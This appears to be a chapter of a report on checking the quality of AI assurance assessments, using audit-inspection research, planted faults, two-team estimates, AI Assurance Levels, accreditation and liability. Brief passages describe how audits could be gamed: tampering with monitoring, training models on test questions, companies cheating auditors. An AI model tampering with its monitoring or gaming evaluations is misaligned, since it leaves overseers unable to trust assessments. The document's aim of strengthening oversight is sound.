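The PCAOB has to inspect every auditor of a company listed in the United States, including foreign auditors, but some foreign governments have refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) uses these refusals to compare foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The two groups did not observably differ before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often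 reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also did less earnings management (adjusting the accounts to make profits look better or steadier). The pattern held in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

Nobody assigned the countries at random, so something else may have changed in those that let inspectors in. The measures are also indirect. An auditor who wanted to impress inspectors could issue more warnings without examining the accounts any more carefully.

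DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, tested that second possibility. They studied the separate opinion that American auditors give on a client's internal controls, the procedures that keep errors out of its accounts. Among Big Four clients, the share with an adverse opinion fell from 10% in 2005 to 1.9% in 2010. Either the controls had improved or auditors were missing more weaknesses. Regulators suspected that auditors were missing more, and in 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on internal control audits.

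An earlier version of the study, DeFond and Lennox (2015), uses 13,933 opinions from 2010 to 2013 to test whether audit firms issue more adverse opinions after inspectors criticise their work on controls. It adjusts for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected every firm in a given year. The predicted share of adverse opinions was 2.0% after inspectors found control-related faults in 2.7% of a firm's inspected audits, and 5.2% after they found such faults in 38.5%.

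Other results suggest that the criticised firms were doing better work, rather than issuing more adverse opinions just to look strict. They gave more adverse opinions to companies whose accounts later turned out to be wrong. Fees also rose at the larger firms, which is consistent with auditors doing more work. And firms that had issued more adverse opinions before an inspection did not get a better result from it, so looking strict would not have helped them.

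Auditors may improve only what inspectors criticise. Inspectors faulted only five of 2,226 audits for how the auditor judged whether the client could stay in business, and DeFond and Lennox found no significant effect on later warnings that a client might fail. Inspectors also criticised some auditors for relying too much on other people's work, an obvious risk in a chain of AI subcontractors. That criticism had no significant effect on later opinions either, though it came up in fewer than 4% of audits.

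The study can't show what would happen without inspections, because the PCAOB inspects every American firm that audits listed companies. It also doesn't establish whether the improvement was worth the higher fees.

Inspection seems to improve some work that inspectors never see. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) studied foreign auditors' non-US-listed clients in 55 countries. An auditor's first inspection improved the audits of these clients too, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

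All these results come from inspectors who opened individual files and could criticise what they found. The disputed American results for 2025 show that inspection results are hard to interpret when outsiders doubt the inspector's independence. Britain's shift towards checking firms' quality systems means that inspectors will grade fewer files. According to the FRC's *An evolved audit supervision approach* (2026), the regulator will inspect fewer audits at firms that consistently do well and no longer aims to inspect the audits of Britain's 350 largest listed companies over a five-year period, though it will add some targeted inspections. The new approach may work, but a new regulator of AI assessors would have less evidence for copying it than for opening files.

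### Planting faults

A complete assessment file shows what the assessor did, but doesn't prove that they could have found a serious problem. A seeded fault tests this directly. Someone plants a known defect in the system or its records without telling the assessor, then checks whether the report mentions it.

Suppose an outside pharmacist makes a private copy of the chatbot, which no customer uses, and adds ten faults to it. One fault makes the copy recommend twice the safe dose of paracetamol for a toddler. Another makes it stop referring people to a pharmacist if they write in Polish.

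If a thin assessment has a 10% chance of finding each fault and a thorough one has a 70% chance, then with a pass mark of four faults out of ten, the thin assessment passes about 1% of the time and the thorough one 99%. For the regulator in the earlier example, who re-examined 5% of reports, this test would cut the penalty needed to make thorough work pay from $6 million to about $3.7 million, even allowing for the few thorough assessors who fail it.

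Seeded faults can also roughly indicate how many real ones remain. If an assessor finds 12 of 20 planted faults and nine real ones, its detection rate is about 60%, so there are probably about 15 real faults, six of them still undetected. But with only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%.

Testing assessors with planted faults works only if those faults are about as hard to find as real ones. A company that wants a flattering score could plant easy ones, so a customer, insurer or regulator should choose the faults. If whoever chooses them has never heard of the drug methotrexate, the score doesn't measure whether the assessor would have thought of it. Planting a fault in a frontier model may also require training a special version, which only the developer can do.

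### Sending a second team

The other direct check is to have a second team assess the same system without seeing the first team's work. Comparing the two teams' lists of faults gives an estimate of how many faults both missed, and ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

Suppose the first team finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, and ten faults are on both lists. The second team therefore found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, its 15 must be half of the total:

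estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, so about five remain undiscovered. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to about 36 through chance alone.

Now suppose both teams build their tests from the same template. They look in the same places, and 14 faults appear on both lists. The estimate falls to 20 × 15 ÷ 14, or about 21, which is also how many different faults they found. Their combined list looks complete, but if 30 faults exist, they have missed nine.

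The two teams' lists were not independent. The formula works only if a fault on the first team's list is no more likely than any other to be on the second team's. A shared template breaks that assumption, and shared training or using the same AI model to write the tests could also break it.

Two independent teams can still underestimate the total, because some faults are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 10 obvious faults that both teams always find, and 20 subtle ones that each team has a one-in-four chance of finding. Each team then finds 15 on average, with about 11 in common. These counts give an estimate of 20 faults, although there are 30.

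If the teams divide the system between them, they will find fewer of the same faults and the estimate will be too high. With only five faults in common, it would be 60. The teams therefore need the same scope but different people, methods and test lists. They also have to agree on what counts as the same fault, or one team might list three problems where the other lists one.

Having a second team repeat the test also helps identify shallow work. If the second team finds eight potentially lethal errors and the first team reported none of them, a regulator has good reason to inspect the first team's files. A smaller gap may be due to bad luck or an honest difference in method.

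### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers also need to know how much confidence an assessment could have justified. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. They say their cost estimates have "very high uncertainty".

| Level of assurance | Typical length | Access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and some internal documents | Anything the company hides, and gaps between its documents and its practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
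| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also internal safety arguments, samples of training and testing logs, and interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their inner workings, and any process or decision | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
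| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced visits | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor mostly trusts the company on everything else, and some other fields would not call this an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor might repeat the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release rules. AAL-4 is meant to be reliable even if the company is actively trying to cheat, and could help two rival countries verify an agreement on AI. Like the two-team estimate, it depends on separate teams that share nothing that could lead them to make the same mistake.

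Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Most of the pre-launch tests described earlier were shorter than the few weeks typical of AAL-1.

Higher levels also protect against an audit that is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. The auditor might test the public model while staff use a riskier one internally, or the company might loosen a safety filter a week after the audit. Parts that are safe separately can also become dangerous when connected. The pharmacy chatbot might give sensible advice and the chain's ordering software might work perfectly, but connecting them could let the chatbot order a repeat prescription for the wrong drug.

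The levels themselves could become a box to tick, because they mainly specify time, access and methods, not how many faults an auditor finds. An auditor could spend six months interviewing people and learn very little. Brundage and colleagues call the levels preliminary sketches and want research into measures of quality that are hard to game. They suggest, among other things, that a second auditor with the same access repeat the audit. Each level could also require auditors to find a minimum share of deliberately planted faults.

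One proposal for maintaining quality as the field grows is a nonprofit body that audits the auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It would set standards, inspect finished audits and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. To make the body harder for one government or the industry to capture, several governments could appoint its board, and many members would come from outside AI and auditing. Until such a body exists, companies, insurers and donors would pay for independent public reports, at least quarterly, under the same proposal. The reports would cover how much auditing capacity there is and how good it is, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

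### Cost, secrets and scarce people

Every company covered by the Illinois law takes in more than $500 million a year, so a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. Cost is a more serious objection for smaller developers. For the pharmacy chain, even AAL-1 would cost more than the $200,000 assumed earlier for a thorough assessment of its chatbot. Brundage and colleagues accept that lower levels make sense where an auditor's mistake would do less harm. They expect automation to cut costs but think auditors may need to spend the savings on more testing as the risks grow.

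Security concerns are harder to dismiss, because each person who can copy a model gives thieves another way to steal it. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen. An auditor who works for several rivals could also unintentionally pass ideas between them. One remedy is a secure computing environment that lets the developer and the auditor protect their secrets from each other. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried one, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

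There may also be too few assessors for strict rules on independence. In other fields, a common warning sign is one client providing more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. To stay within 15%, a firm needs at least seven clients of equal size, and there are not many more frontier developers than that. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. They would also let recent employees of a developer help with its audit in narrow technical roles. These exceptions are practical, but they trade some independence for expertise. Refusing them could be worse if a law required more AAL-2 audits than competent firms could supply, because some firms would then probably sell AAL-1 work as AAL-2.

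### Accrediting firms and certifying people

Accreditation is a check on the certifiers themselves. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for such certifiers. In September 2025, UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, was applying the general standard and watching certifiers carry out assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers were close to approval, and another 12 had applied.

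By watching an assessment, UKAS could spot an auditor who doesn't understand AI or who accepts a policy without asking for evidence that anyone follows it. But the certifier may send its best people that day. Accreditation also checks the chatbot only indirectly. UKAS checks the certifier, the certifier checks the chain's procedures, and the procedures are supposed to make the chatbot safe. Each organisation could have its paperwork in order without anyone asking the chatbot about methotrexate. Unannounced reviews of finished assessments, with a few deliberately planted faults, would test more than a scheduled visit.

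The UK government prefers to start with professional certification, which applies to individuals, because standards for assurance are still developing and certifying particular methods now could imply a consensus that doesn't exist. It suggests starting with auditors, whose work is relatively mature. Courses and certificates for AI auditors already exist, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any of them. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* describes the work of the BCS consortium as building blocks for a future certification scheme.

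A good exam would identify analysts who believe that 500 stock safety prompts are a proper test of a medical chatbot, but it can't identify skilled analysts who do shallow work because they have only two hours for the job.

Groves and colleagues heard several other doubts in their interviews. One person involved in certification said some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to know which are which. If experienced assessors don't bother with a certificate, having one could become a sign of inexperience. A certificate for AI in general might also give someone the confidence to approve a system in a field they don't understand. When asked who should run a certification scheme, many interviewees suggested their own organisation.

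Groves and colleagues recommend separate qualification tracks for different specialisms, such as health care. Some interviewees also wanted regulators to act against certified people who break professional rules. Without such enforcement, an assessor could pass one exam and then sign shallow reports for years.

### Publishing methods and naming people

When assessors publish their methods, outsiders can catch some shallow work for free. For example, if a report on a chatbot that gives medical advice said that all 500 test prompts came from a general safety list, a pharmacist would know that the assessor had not tested that advice. Anyone comparing reports could also notice the same tests used at very different companies, which the AICPA's peer reviewers now look for in SOC 2 files.

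AEF-1, the evaluator standard mentioned earlier, calls for disclosure of who did the evaluation, what it covered, and any limits on access and publication. Brundage and colleagues also want the report to list what the auditor left out and why, including cases where the company refused access. They suggest that auditors record their questions, measures and success criteria before seeing any results, so that they can't later choose the most flattering ones.

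These disclosures can turn into standard wording, such as "no assessment can identify every risk", which applies to every report and so doesn't help readers judge a particular one. A specific statement, such as "we tested no questions about children's doses", is more useful. Publishing every prompt would let developers train their models to pass the tests. The assessor can instead publish how it wrote the tests and how many distinct ideas they covered, and show the questions only to a second assessor or a regulator.

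Requiring a named person to sign an assessment makes it harder for a careless assessor to avoid personal responsibility. The Illinois law requires such a signature, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that a similar requirement improved financial audits. They also warn that a lead auditor could sign for an audit when a subcontractor did all the real work.

A signature adds little assurance if the signer has read only a summary. At BF Borgers, the files recorded reviews by senior people that never took place. The signed statement could say what each person did, for example that the hospital pharmacist read all 60 methotrexate conversations and the lead assessor read the seven failures. A false statement would then be a specific lie that a regulator can check against the software's access logs.

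### Making assessors pay

Liability applies after someone has been hurt. If a customer took methotrexate every day on the chatbot's advice, a court could order the assessor to hand over its files and ask an expert whether competent work would have found the danger. This could expose shallow work that was lawful and passed every formal check, but it would probably miss shallow assessments that caused no visible harm.

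Liability can also discourage good work. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors usually have much less money than the developers they assess. They may turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an outside check. A developer could also sue over an honest but damaging report. An assessor who fears lawsuits from clients more than from injured users has a reason to keep criticism mild.

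The proposed remedy is a limited safe harbour, which would protect assessors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Brundage and colleagues warn against a version in which neither the assessor nor the developer is liable for harm. Also, if following a list of good practices protects an assessor in court, its lawyers will want staff to complete the list and may discourage them from doing more. To qualify for protection, assessors should therefore also have to make a judgement about the particular system, such as a written explanation of how it could seriously hurt someone.

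Compulsory insurance would help injured people get paid when an assessor has few assets. But it also moves the loss to the insurer, so it deters shallow assessments only if the insurer checks the assessor's work or charges careless assessors more.

Regulators can penalise shallow assessments by publishing bad results, fining the assessor or withdrawing its accreditation. Publicity alone may be a weak penalty. DeFond and Lennox cite a 2010 study in which American audit firms did not lose significant market share after unfavourable inspection reports, but they also cite interviews suggesting that bad results harm individual auditors' pay and promotion prospects. Scandals and formal sanctions seem to hurt firms more. *Audit quality following regulatory enforcement* describes earlier studies in which firms lost clients after such events, and others suggesting that sanctioned firms may improve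 their training and quality control.

### Terms to put in the contract and the report

The pharmacy chain could put the following terms in its next contract without waiting for a regulator. A hospital or insurer that relies on assessments could refuse any report produced under a contract that lacks them.

1. **The assessor chooses the tests and can widen the scope.** The report lists what the assessor left out and any access that the chain refused.
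2. **The report gives the number of distinct test ideas as well as the number of prompts.** Otherwise, 3,000 variations on ten questions look as convincing as 3,000 separate questions.
3. **The report names the version tested and the changes that would make the result out of date.** A new underlying model or a looser safety filter should trigger a retest.
4. **The report names the lead assessor, the subcontractors and the subject experts.** Each signs a statement of what they read and decided.
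5. **An outside expert can plant faults without warning.** The report states how many the assessor found.
6. **The assessor keeps the transcripts, settings and marking rules for three years.** A second team can then repeat the work, using its own test ideas as well as the original ones.
7. **The chain doesn't train the chatbot on the test questions.** The assessor can include a few unique phrases that would later reveal whether it did.
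8. **The report lists findings that the assessor dropped or softened after the chain saw the draft, with reasons.**
9. **Before testing starts, the chain names the person who can delay the launch and the results that would make them do so.** The fee stays the same whatever the assessor finds.

Some of these terms cost almost nothing. Repeat assessments are expensive, but not every job needs one. If a regulator repeated one in ten assessments at $200,000 each, this would add an average of $20,000 per assessment. The regulator should choose most of them at random and keep the choice secret until the first report is final, so that every assessor has to work as if a second team might check the same system.

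The regulator should also publish the results promptly, with the assessor's name. DeFond and Lennox found a somewhat weaker response when they measured from the end of an inspection instead of the report date. Firms may have needed time to change their methods, but some may have waited until the criticism was official.
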